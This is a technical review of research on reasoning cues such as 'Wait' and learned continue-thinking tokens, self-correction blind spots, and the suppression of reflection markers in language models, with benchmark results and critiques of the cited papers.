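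The extra tokens might also help more if they were used for separate attempts at the problem. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, used "Wait" to enforce minimum trace lengths. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3%, 56.7%, 53.3% and 66.7% with minimums of 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, and 66.7% again with 24,000. When the 24,000-token budget was divided among three separate attempts and a final call to combine them, the model scored 80.0%, solving four more problems. Dividing the budget did not help an 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, which scored 40.0% both ways.

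### A cue trained for the purpose

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, trained a new token to serve as the cue instead of choosing an existing word. A model receives each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. They gave the new token the embedding of "Wait", then adjusted it by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics questions while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They forced the model to continue once per attempt in training and up to three times in testing.

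With up to two continuations, the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K-Platinum rose from 78.4% to 79.7% with "Wait" and to 82.6% with the learned token. The results below are for up to three continuations and a limit of 9,216 tokens. The researchers sampled six answers to each of the 1,209 questions, which makes this a much better comparison of cues than a single run on 30 problems.

| Text added | R1-Qwen 1.5B | R1-Qwen 7B | R1-Llama 8B |
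|---|---|---|---|
| No budget forcing | 78.1% | 88.8% | 78.4% |
| "Alternatively" | 78.8% | 89.3% | 79.8% |
| "Hmm" | 79.5% | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| "Wait" | 80.1% | 91.7% | 84.9% |
| "Critique your previous step and try again" | 76.1% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| Learned token | 83.7% | 94.9% | 93.8% |

"Wait" and "Hmm" perform about equally, and "Alternatively" does worse than either. "Alternatively" beat "Wait" by about ten points when Chang and colleagues placed it after solutions that were all wrong. Here most of the models' first answers were right, so a push towards a different method was presumably less useful. The best word may therefore depend on where it is placed.

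Part of the learned token's apparent benefit came from better answer formatting. A script first looked for the final answer inside a box, and if it found none, another language model checked whether the answer was right. When only the script was used, "Wait" lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9%, and the learned token raised it to 80.9%. With the second check included, both raised accuracy, but the learned token's gain shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6. "Wait" had made the model box its answers less often, while the learned token had made it box them more often, which is unsurprising because the token's training also rewarded correct formatting.

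On AIME 2024, with 64 attempts per problem, the Llama-based model's score rose from 35.7% to 38.4% with "Wait" and to 41.3% with the learned token, but neither cue clearly helped the two Qwen-based models. Ringel and colleagues suggest that the problems were too hard. The limit of 8,192 tokens per problem probably also contributed, because the smallest model already used close to 8,000, which left little room for another round.

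Training took about five days per model on eight graphics processors. The learned token helped only where a fixed word also helped, so the researchers recommend trying "Wait" first.

### Loops, repeats and lost answers

Loops are the easiest failure to spot because the same passage repeats. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loops when they blocked the end-of-thinking token too often. In *Reasoning Cache*, later rounds became repetitive and rarely changed the answer. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* reports that, across models and benchmarks, accuracy usually rises with extra thinking at first and then falls.

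Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, attribute the decline to repetitive and contradictory rounds, which accumulate until the model can no longer combine them into a single line of reasoning. Their method lets the model refer back, while reasoning, only to the problem, its first attempt and the shortest later round, since shorter rounds are less likely to contain a struggle with a bad approach. In two R1-distilled models, this gave higher and steadier accuracy than ordinary budget forcing.

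In Wu's tests, DeepSeek-V3's responses to the first and second "Wait" were identical in 86.7% of cases. Responses sometimes opened with a phrase like "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the earlier solution, which makes the repetition harder to notice. More random sampling made the text more varied, but most answers stayed the same, and DeepSeek-V3's initial accuracy fell from 28.3% to 20%. Penalizing repeated words was also largely ineffective.

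The most serious failure is changing a right answer to a wrong one. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model in Wu's example first chose 9.11, switched to the correct 9.8 after one "Wait", and went back to 9.11 after the next. Someone who read only the final answer wouldn't know the model had got it right. Average accuracy can also hide such losses. About 7% of the time on GSM8K-Platinum, the smallest model with Ringel and colleagues' learned token was right where the ordinary model was wrong, but about 3% of the time it was wrong where the ordinary model was right. An evaluator can count corrections and losses separately by recording the answer before the first cue and after each cue.

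## Making a model catch an error in its own earlier text

A model may leave "17 × 24 = 398" uncorrected in its own text because it can't do the multiplication or because it doesn't check. A cue such as "Wait" is much more likely to help in the second case. Tsui built *Self-Correction Bench* to tell the two cases apart by showing a model the same error once as the user's and once as its own.

### One error in two places

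When the error is the user's, the question and the wrong answer are both in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. When the error is the model's own, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues from a wrong answer placed at the start of its turn, as if the model had just written it. The wording is the same in both cases, and only the markers that show whose turn it is change position. A model that corrects 398 in the user's message can clearly correct that error, so inability can't explain why it leaves 398 uncorrected in its own turn.

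| Dataset | Size | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | Wrong answers to trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | School word problems in which GPT-4.1 added a mistake to one step and followed it to a wrong answer |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Real mistakes by language models in solutions to harder mathematics problems |

Tsui tested 14 open-weight models. Four were Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, and the others had no reasoning training. Each could write up to 1,024 tokens. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded whether the final answer was right. Its grades matched those of both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 95.0% of a sample of 238 responses.

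The blind spot is the share of its correction ability that a model loses when the error is its own:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with own error}}{\text{accuracy with user's error}}$$

For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer on 36.3% of the word problems when the error was its own and on 55.6% when it was the user's. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347. A blind spot of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from its own errors. The value is negative if the model recovers from its own errors more often than from the user's.

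A model can have a small blind spot and still fail to correct many errors. On PRM800K-SC, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces had a blind spot of only 0.005, because it recovered from 48.9% of its own errors and 49.1% of the user's.

### How large the gap is, and how much "Wait" closes it

The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. These are their average accuracies:

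| Condition | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's error | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Own error, no cue | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own error, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Own error, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own error, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions with no cue, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of its own errors and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Commercial models had the problem too, at least in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they were the user's but only 42.7% when they were its own. Its average blind spot over the three datasets was 41.4%. Four open-weight models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on two tasks outside mathematics, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects.

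Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. That figure measures the reduction in the gap, and many errors remained. On PRM800K-SC, the models still failed on about half the problems. "But" and "However" also helped a lot, though they scored nearly 20 points lower than "Wait" on the word problems. Because the text before the cue is always wrong, the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

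Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. These models often write "Wait" on their own. For example, QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait," on 72.5% of the word problems.

Qwen3-14B allows a particularly clean comparison because the same weights can run with or without reasoning. Averaged over the three datasets, it recovered from 11.7% of its own errors with reasoning off, 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 84.3% with reasoning on. The model could therefore already correct most of these errors without reasoning, but rarely did so unless "Wait" was added. In Qwen3-32B, adding "Wait" closed most but not all of the gap, with recovery rates of 4.5%, 79.3% and 89.4% in the same three settings. The benchmark only tests recovery from an error already in the text, so these results don't show that "Wait" can replace reasoning on problems in general.

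### The model's role and the word "Wait"

To find out what changes inside the model, Tsui compared its activations, the long lists of numbers with which each layer represents a token. For each problem $i$, Tsui recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of the error in both positions, and averaged the difference over all $N$ problems:

$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h^{(i)}_{\text{own}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}} \right)$$

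The result, $d$, is a direction in activation space that Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. If it affects whether the model corrects an error, subtracting it while the model processes its own error should produce more corrections. Tsui tested this steering at layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with a random direction of the same size as a control. The results below are for the word problems.

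| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Own error, no steering | 1.9% | 19.0% |
| Subtracting 3 × $d$ | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| Random direction, same size | 1.9% | 19.1% |
| Subtracting 5 × $d$ | 31.4% | 60.8% |
| Random direction, same size | 2.8% | 19.2% |
| User's error, no steering | 65.2% | 89.5% |

This is good evidence that the direction influences correction, though strong steering closed only part of the gap. A direction computed on the word problems also worked on PRM800K-SC, where three times $d$ raised Llama's accuracy from 2.0% to 13.4%. At the strongest setting, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before it corrected the error, as if its earlier text were a message to answer. That setting is also the least reliable. Steering Qwen in the opposite direction, which should have reduced corrections, raised its accuracy on the word problems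 to 27.6%.

The direction may not represent authorship as such. In Tsui's design, the text's role and its place in the conversation always change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In experiments on models judging their own work, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) varies both the layout of the conversation and who really produced the work. Its main hypothesis is that the layout matters most. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports more direct evidence that some models internally mark messages as their own. Writing that marker into a user's message led a model to claim the message. But twelve of the 25 models compared lacked the marker, so it can't be the full explanation for every model.

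"Wait" seems to work in a different way. If it made the model treat its earlier text as the user's, it would move the activations in the same direction as steering does. Tsui found that it moved them by an average of only −0.09$d$ in Llama and −0.01$d$ in Qwen, compared with the −3$d$ and −5$d$ used in steering. Yet on PRM800K-SC the word worked better than steering at any strength, bringing Llama to 19.4% and Qwen to 44.2%, while the best steering results were 13.4% and 26.6%.

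Tsui guesses that models learn in pre-training that re-examination tends to follow words like "Wait". The measurement covers only one layer of two fairly small models, so there could still be a role-related effect elsewhere in the network.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait" from how small changes spread through a model as it writes. They represent each step by a matrix $J_t$, which describes how a small change in the model's internal state affects its next state. Multiplying the matrices for $T$ steps gives the error-propagation operator, $F_T$. When this operator is applied repeatedly, disturbances die away if its spectral radius, $\rho$, is below 1, and some grow if it is above 1.

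According to the theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. A cue has a sensitivity $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly it disturbs the model's state, and it triggers correction when

$$\kappa > \frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

Petrova and Vejsiu put the sensitivity of "Wait" at about 0.243. This is well above the threshold for $\rho = 0.95$, which is 0.05 / 1.95, or about 0.026. They present this as an explanation of Tsui's 89.3%.

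In this theory, a model with $\rho = 0.95$ has no blind spot, so there is nothing for "Wait" to fix. The two text models in which Petrova and Vejsiu measured a large blind spot had values of 1.22 and 1.31, which make the threshold negative, so any cue would pass. They acknowledge that the threshold rules out no cues in this range and say that reinforcement learning must first lower $\rho$. But "Wait" tripled the accuracy of one of these models, Qwen2.5 7B, on PRM800K-SC in Tsui's test without any training.

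The proof also has problems. Its algebra shows that the sensitivity must be below the threshold, but the text concludes that it must be above. The proof treats a user's error as a token in the prompt and the model's own error as a disturbance of the internal state, but in Tsui's test both errors are the same tokens in the text the model reads.

The theory is best read as a conjecture, because the remaining evidence is a correlation across four models that differ in many other ways, which can't establish a cause. The two models with $\rho$ above 1 had blind spots of over 60%, and two reasoning models with $\rho$ below 1 had blind spots of under 10%. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the paper gives 64.5% as the average for these four models, but its separate results for them average about 36%.

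### Training data as a cause

Tsui offers a simpler explanation for the blind spot, which is that people who write example answers for training rarely leave a mistake in and then correct it, so the models have little to imitate. In five widely used instruction datasets, the typical example contained no words like "Wait", "But" or "Hold on". In two datasets of traces by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

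Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short traces from one of the reasoning datasets, and the average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of checking rather than the solutions to similar problems.

| Dataset | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Own error, after | User's error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
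| SCLI5 | 0.829 | 0.088 | 61.9% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 0.971 | 0.347 | 36.3% | 55.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 0.889 | 0.212 | 23.2% | 29.5% |

Part of this improvement comes from a smaller denominator. On the word problems, fine-tuning reduced the share of the user's errors that the model corrected from 65.2% to 55.6%. If that share had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot after training would have been 0.443 instead of 0.347. Most of the improvement is still real, because the model's accuracy with its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

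DeepSeek's two Llama-based R1 models, which were trained on about 600,000 traces, had an average blind spot 84.1% smaller than that of the models Tsui compared them with. These results show that examples of correction can largely remove the blind spot. A lack of such examples is therefore a plausible cause, although the compared models also differ in other parts of their training.

### Errors the model really made

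The 64.5% figure is for planted errors, and Tsui says explicitly that it doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. A planted error may be unlike anything the model would write, which could make it easier to spot.

Tsui therefore also used mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected. The blind spot formula doesn't help here because the sample contains only uncorrected mistakes. A model's accuracy on its own errors is zero by definition, so its blind spot would be 100% if it could correct even one of them in the user's message. The share of mistakes that a model corrects when they appear in the user's message is more informative, and it was between 4.3% and 10.8%.

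Qwen2.5 7B corrected 89.5% of the mistakes planted in word problems when they were the user's, but only 6.4% of its own mistakes from a collection of mathematics solutions. Some of the difference is because the problems in that collection are harder. When the two olympiad-level sources were left out, it corrected 12.5% of its own mistakes.

The blind spot is real for these models but accounts for a small part of what goes wrong. They could have fixed at least 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they left uncorrected. They may have been able to fix some of the others with a different prompt, but many were probably beyond their ability.

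Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, studied the real failures of reasoning models. They took failed traces by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. In their examples, it often reached the right answer from an early cut and rarely from a late one. Adding "Wait" or "Hmm" at the cut, or an instruction to solve the problem differently, made about as little difference as adding the word "turtle". When they put the same text in a new user turn, the model recovered substantially more often.

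They then built a correction method on this result. One small network picks out answers that are probably wrong, and another chooses where to cut the trace. The method then adds a new user turn, "Resolve this concisely." Across four reasoning models and six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 37.1% for ordinary sampling.

Some of this gain must come from models finishing in time, so the blind spot, here in reasoning models with real errors, can't explain all of it. The experiments had a fixed token limit, and many traces ran into it before reaching an answer. The new user turn closes the unfinished trace and asks the model to be brief. The largest gains were for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which went from 5.8% to 43.8% on AIME 2024, and the limit had frequently cut its traces short. When Jeon and colleagues doubled the limit, their method's lead over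 the best competing one shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9.

The failure of "Wait" here is easier to explain. Reasoning models already write the word many times in a trace, and if they haven't found the error in those checks, one more probably won't help.

### Why some studies find that models recover well

Several experiments that alter a model's reasoning partway through seem to contradict the blind spot. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran the largest (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, 2026). They had nine reasoning models solve problems, changed the traces at five different points, and let each model continue from its own altered trace. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning. On most problems, most models still reached the right answer in at least five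 of eight attempts. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with their own reasoning between those steps.

These were reasoning models, which have little or no blind spot in Tsui's test either. The design also made recovery easier. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, and in most conditions they changed a single step, so a model that noticed the bad step could continue from its own successful work before that step.

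Under these conditions, there was little left for a cue to improve. On logic puzzles, adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point. But it added 20.5 points when it followed the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning early in the trace.

Recovery can be slow, however. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened QwQ-32B's reasoning by 167% on average and the smallest model's by 665%. A wrong step lengthened their reasoning by only 16% and 32%, respectively.

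*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* disagrees with Tsui less than its conclusion suggests. The models do correct errors, and the abstract calls this self-correction robust, but most of them still scored far below normal. With one error planted in the first 100 tokens of its own solution, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1% on GSM8K, and the 7-billion-parameter Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Only DeepSeek-R1 came close to its normal score, with 89.3% instead of 96.4%. The baselines also differ, because this experiment compares a model with its own undisturbed performance, while Tsui compares it with its performance on the same error in the user's message.

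The style of the text also affects recovery. QwQ 32B Preview solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems after an error in its own opening, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. R1 still solved 87.0% in the second case. Style also mattered when Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace without changing its meaning. The paraphrase cut the share of sentences expressing doubt about the reasoning so far from about 15% to below 8%, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any of the other changes, including the deliberately wrong ones. They conclude that expressions of doubt help models recover, though this isn't certain because the paraphrase changed more than the doubt. Still, tidying up a trace before giving it back to a model risks removing the style in which the model checks itself.

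Reasoning models do much worse when the whole beginning of the trace is wrong or irrelevant. Yang and colleagues tested this by starting the trace with such reasoning, which left the model no sound reasoning of its own to return to. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% relative to its original value. Adding the cue "But wait, let me think again" recovered at most 34 percentage points.

Reasoning models show a gap that resembles the blind spot. When Yang and colleagues asked the larger models to judge whether a passage was relevant to the question, they identified irrelevant passages almost perfectly, but they followed the same passages when these appeared in their own traces. They were poor at recognising incorrect reasoning in either setting. With short irrelevant passages, the largest model recovered less often than the smallest.

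Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these short passages. In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but it rechecked details of the irrelevant problem without detecting that it was solving the wrong one.

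## Deciding when a cue helps and when to suppress reflection

A model that stops to reconsider may recheck the wrong thing, and every check uses tokens. Some researchers therefore add cues only when the model's confidence in an answer seems low, while others stop the model from writing "Wait" at all. Both policies have raised accuracy in some models and lowered it in others.

### Do models have "aha moments"?

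In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (January 2026) looked for the sudden realisations that DeepSeek-AI had reported. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. They saved the model every 50 training steps and had each of the 20 saved versions answer every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. With shorter runs of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, this produced over a million traces.

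Software searched each trace for phrases such as "wait" or "hold on". If it found one, GPT-4o checked whether the model had also changed its approach, for example by switching methods or rejecting an earlier result. GPT-4o found such a shift in 6.31% of traces. In a sample of 20 traces, its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 90%, though pairs of annotators agreed on only about 70%.

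For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without, but this comparison is misleading because over 80% of the shifts were in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The results for mathematics alone are more informative. The last column comes from a regression that compares attempts at the same problem.

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Difference on the same problem |
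|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −5.3 points |

Much of the raw gap evidently arises because models change approach more often on hard problems. The remaining difference doesn't prove that changing approach does harm, since a model may change approach when an attempt is already going wrong. On crosswords, traces in which the model changed approach were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the regression.

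The paper's formal definition of an aha moment is stricter. It applies to one problem at one training checkpoint, $k$, and has three conditions:

1. Every earlier checkpoint solved the problem in less than a share $\delta_1$ of its attempts.
2. Every earlier checkpoint changed approach in less than a share $\delta_2$ of its attempts.
3. At checkpoint $k$, attempts with a shift are right more often than attempts in general: $P_k(\text{correct} \mid \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct}) > \delta_3$.

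Suppose all three thresholds are 1/8 and there are eight attempts per checkpoint. The earlier checkpoints must then have no right answers and no shifts. If two of the eight attempts at checkpoint $k$ are right, and one of those two is the only attempt with a shift, accuracy is 1 for attempts with a shift and 0.25 overall. The difference is 0.75, which passes. A single lucky attempt can produce this result, so the researchers also describe a statistical test to screen out noise. Even with the best thresholds for each temperature, aha moments made up at most 0.57% of problem-checkpoint pairs in mathematics.

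Shifts also didn't become more useful as training went on, but this was a limited test of what reinforcement learning can do. Training raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score rose by more than 60 points. The prompt also limited mathematics answers to 750 tokens, leaving little room to abandon one method and complete another. In this set-up, DeepSeek-R1 solved only about 54% of MATH-500 problems when it didn't change approach, far fewer than s1-32B solved in its own tests. The paper is also inconsistent about how often R1 changed approach on MATH-500, giving at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another.

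### A second attempt after an uncertain answer

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then tested whether an added cue would do better than spontaneous shifts. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \ln p_t(v)$$

A model that gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. With two equally likely tokens, the entropy is 0.69. The procedure was:

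1. The model answers normally, and software averages the entropy over the tokens it writes.
2. Within each kind of problem, the software marks the fifth of attempts with the highest average.
3. The model answers again with the same settings and an added cue, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."
4. The software compares the accuracy of the two answers.

The researchers gave the cue on every attempt and compared the uncertain fifth with the rest afterwards. The paper's main result, an accuracy gain of 8.41 points on MATH-500 (from 32.2% to 40.6%), is therefore for all attempts. On crosswords the gain was 0.45 points, and on Rush Hour it was 0.01.

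In a larger set of mathematics attempts, accuracy rose on the second attempt by 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth, as measured by entropy, and by 5.8 points in the rest. Repeating only the most uncertain fifth would have raised overall accuracy by about 3.1 points, compared with 7.7 for repeating everything, so selecting by entropy gives 40% of the gain with 20% of the second attempts.

The evidence is mixed on whether entropy itself predicts when a cue helps. After controlling for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy had almost no relationship with the accuracy of the second answer in either Qwen model, and a slightly negative one in Llama. But a smaller follow-up with three other cues found a strong positive relationship.

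The procedure as a whole worked for the Qwen models, but the paper reports no second attempt without the cue, so we can't tell how much the cue contributed. Chance alone can't explain the overall gain, because a fresh attempt with the same prompt and settings should be right as often as the first, on average. But the cue also included an instruction to think step by step, and a second pass may help by giving the model more tokens or a draft to work from. The larger gain in the uncertain fifth isn't necessarily due to the cue either. Selecting unusually uncertain attempts also tends to select those that went unusually badly, and a fresh attempt would probably do better anyway. A second attempt with a neutral sentence in place of the cue would help to isolate the cue's effect.

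The procedure made Llama 3.1 8B worse. The paper's counts of changed answers show why:

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Change | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.4 points | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | +6.0 points | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | −4.2 points | 37% |

Setting the change in Zhang's formula to zero gives the break-even accuracy, $r / (r + h)$, where $r$ is the recovery rate and $h$ is the harm rate. A second attempt helps only if the model starts below this accuracy. The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate as it fixed wrong ones, and it gained overall only because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong.

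### Stopping the model from writing "Wait"

Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach with NoWait. They collected the words that QwQ-32B used most often to open new stretches of reasoning, including "wait", "but", "check", "maybe" and "again". For each model, they found every token containing one of these words and excluded accidental matches, such as "Ohio" for "oh". While the model writes, NoWait gives these tokens a very low score, so their probability is practically zero.

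Traces became up to 27% to 51% shorter, depending on the model, with little loss of accuracy. The largest reductions were on questions about images. On three mathematics competitions, the traces of three models trained with reinforcement learning became 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +6.0 points. Distilled models, which are fine-tuned on a stronger model's traces, did much worse. The results below are for AIME 2025.

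| Model | Normal accuracy | With NoWait | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B (distilled) | 78.0% | 61.3% | −18% |
| Qwen3-8B (distilled) | 74.6% | 60.0% | −15% |
| R1-Qwen 7B (distilled) | 40.0% | 31.3% | −40% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they imitated, which the ban disrupts. Size may also matter, since these distilled models are smaller than the two 32-billion-parameter models. Some models that weren't distilled lost accuracy too. Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, and Kimi-VL, which reasons about images, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one visual test while its traces shrank by 60%.

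The models kept checking their work after NoWait removed particular words, so the results show that some models can do without those words, not that reflection is useless. In one example, Qwen3-32B found that x = 27 and y = 9, wrote "Hold on" and substituted both numbers into the original equations. Later it wrote "BUT" and "ALTERNATIVE" in capitals, although both words were on the list of words to remove, and solved the problem again by another method. A visual model wrote the Chinese word for "another" and the Spanish word for "other" in the middle of English sentences.

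Results from similar experiments conflict. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that penalising words like "wait" and "hmm" shortened MATH-500 responses by about 1,000 tokens each and barely changed accuracy at any difficulty level. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), banning a set of "thinking tokens" significantly lowered accuracy in mathematics, while banning the same number of other tokens made little difference. The researchers in the second study chose the thinking tokens because they occurred where the reasoning seemed to carry the most information, so the ban may have removed more useful words than the penalty did.

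Blocking reflection markers more selectively may avoid the trade-off. *ConCISE* (2025) reports that models often reflect on steps that are already correct, apparently because their confidence is low. *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) tested R1-Qwen 7B on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems. Blocking markers at a fixed rate made the model considerably less accurate, but blocking them according to how certain it was of its current answer shortened responses by 41.9% with no loss of accuracy.

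*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that when a reflection only confirms what the model has already written, its first word tends to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. Blocking "wait" only when its probability was low shortened the output and preserved performance. When the model needed to reflect, it could often still do so using another word.

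### Too much and too little reflection

*CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model's reflection can fail. In under-reflection, the model writes few reflection markers and settles early on a wrong answer. In over-reflection, it keeps writing them and may come close to the right answer but continue past it.

They first tested a constant penalty on markers. They sorted R1-Qwen 7B's answers to MATH-500 into three groups by length and number of markers, with accuracies of 92%, 71% and 21%. The penalty helped the group with the longest answers and the most markers, but hurt the other two. In one seating problem from the middle group, the model normally wrote 32 markers and got the right answer, but with the penalty it wrote 11 and got it wrong.

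Fan and colleagues call the three groups easy, medium and hard, but the grouping depends on what the model wrote. A long answer full of markers may come from a hard problem or from a model repeating its reasoning on a moderate one. The result is therefore better evidence for suppressing markers in rambling answers than for suppressing them on difficult problems in general.

Their own method, CyclicReflex, alternately encourages and discourages markers. Before the software picks token number $t$, it adds $\delta(t)$ to the score of every marker:

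$$\delta(t) = A \left| \frac{4 \left( (t - C/4) \bmod C \right)}{C} - 2 \right| - A$$

Here $A$ is the largest adjustment and $C$ is the length of a cycle in tokens. With $A = 5$ and $C = 600$, the adjustment rises from 0 to +5 at token 150, falls to −5 at token 450 and returns to 0 at token 600. Adding 5 to a score multiplies the token's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. If "wait" normally had a 1% probability, that would rise to about 60% at the peak and fall below 0.01% at the low point, ignoring other sampling settings.

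The researchers compared several schedules in R1-Qwen 7B:

| Adjustment to markers | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 43% | 31% | 81% |
| Constant penalty | 87% | 43% | 30% | 85% |
| Constant boost | 85% | 40% | 33% | 83% |
| Random | 82% | 41% | 30% | 79% |
| Boost that declines into a penalty | 87% | 45% | 33% | 87% |
| CyclicReflex | 89% | 50% | 37% | 90% |

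CyclicReflex also beat ordinary generation in five other models, without making the answers much longer. But Fan and colleagues searched for the best $A$ and $C$ for different benchmarks and don't mention using separate problems for tuning. Trying many settings on 30 or 40 problems will usually turn up one that solves an extra problem or two by luck. CyclicReflex's lead over the declining schedule is about that size on the two AIME sets and AMC, so the case for a repeating cycle is weak.

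The evidence that suppression can impair self-correction is stronger. The researchers took 50 problems that R1-Qwen 7B had answered incorrectly and gave the model back a quarter, half or all of its faulty reasoning. It recovered markedly less often with the constant penalty than in ordinary generation, and more often with CyclicReflex. In one case, the faulty reasoning included 97 among the numbers whose digits add up to 8. The model rechecked the list and removed 97 only with CyclicReflex.

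Too many markers can also lower accuracy because the model runs out of tokens before it finishes. Qwen3-4B scored 13% on AIME 2024 in Fan and colleagues' tests, which allowed 8,192 tokens per answer, and 70% in Wang and colleagues' tests, which allowed 32,768. Part of a policy's gain under a tight limit may therefore come from finishing in time, as with Jeon and colleagues' method.

### A decision rule

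The table combines these results. "Measured" means that an experiment tested the policy directly, and "inferred" means that it follows from other results.

| Situation | Policy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong more often than its break-even point allows | Add a cue and a second attempt | Measured gains in two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics; the threshold is inferred |
| The model is usually right | Keep the first answer | Inferred from the break-even formula |
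| Second attempts are too expensive to use everywhere | Use them on the most uncertain answers | Inferred from gains measured in one model |
| A model trained with reinforcement learning is solving mathematics, and tokens are expensive | Ban markers | Measured in three models |
| A distilled model is solving hard problems | Leave markers alone | Measured in several models |
| The software can estimate the model's certainty | Suppress markers only when certainty is high | Measured in one model on one benchmark |
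| An answer is long and full of markers | Discourage further markers | Inferred from whole answers grouped after the fact |

Difficulty alone is a poor guide to whether a cue will help, because harder problems leave more wrong answers to fix but also make each fix less likely. It's safer to measure $r$ and $h$ on a few hundred problems of the intended kind with known answers, and to compare the results against a second attempt without the cue.

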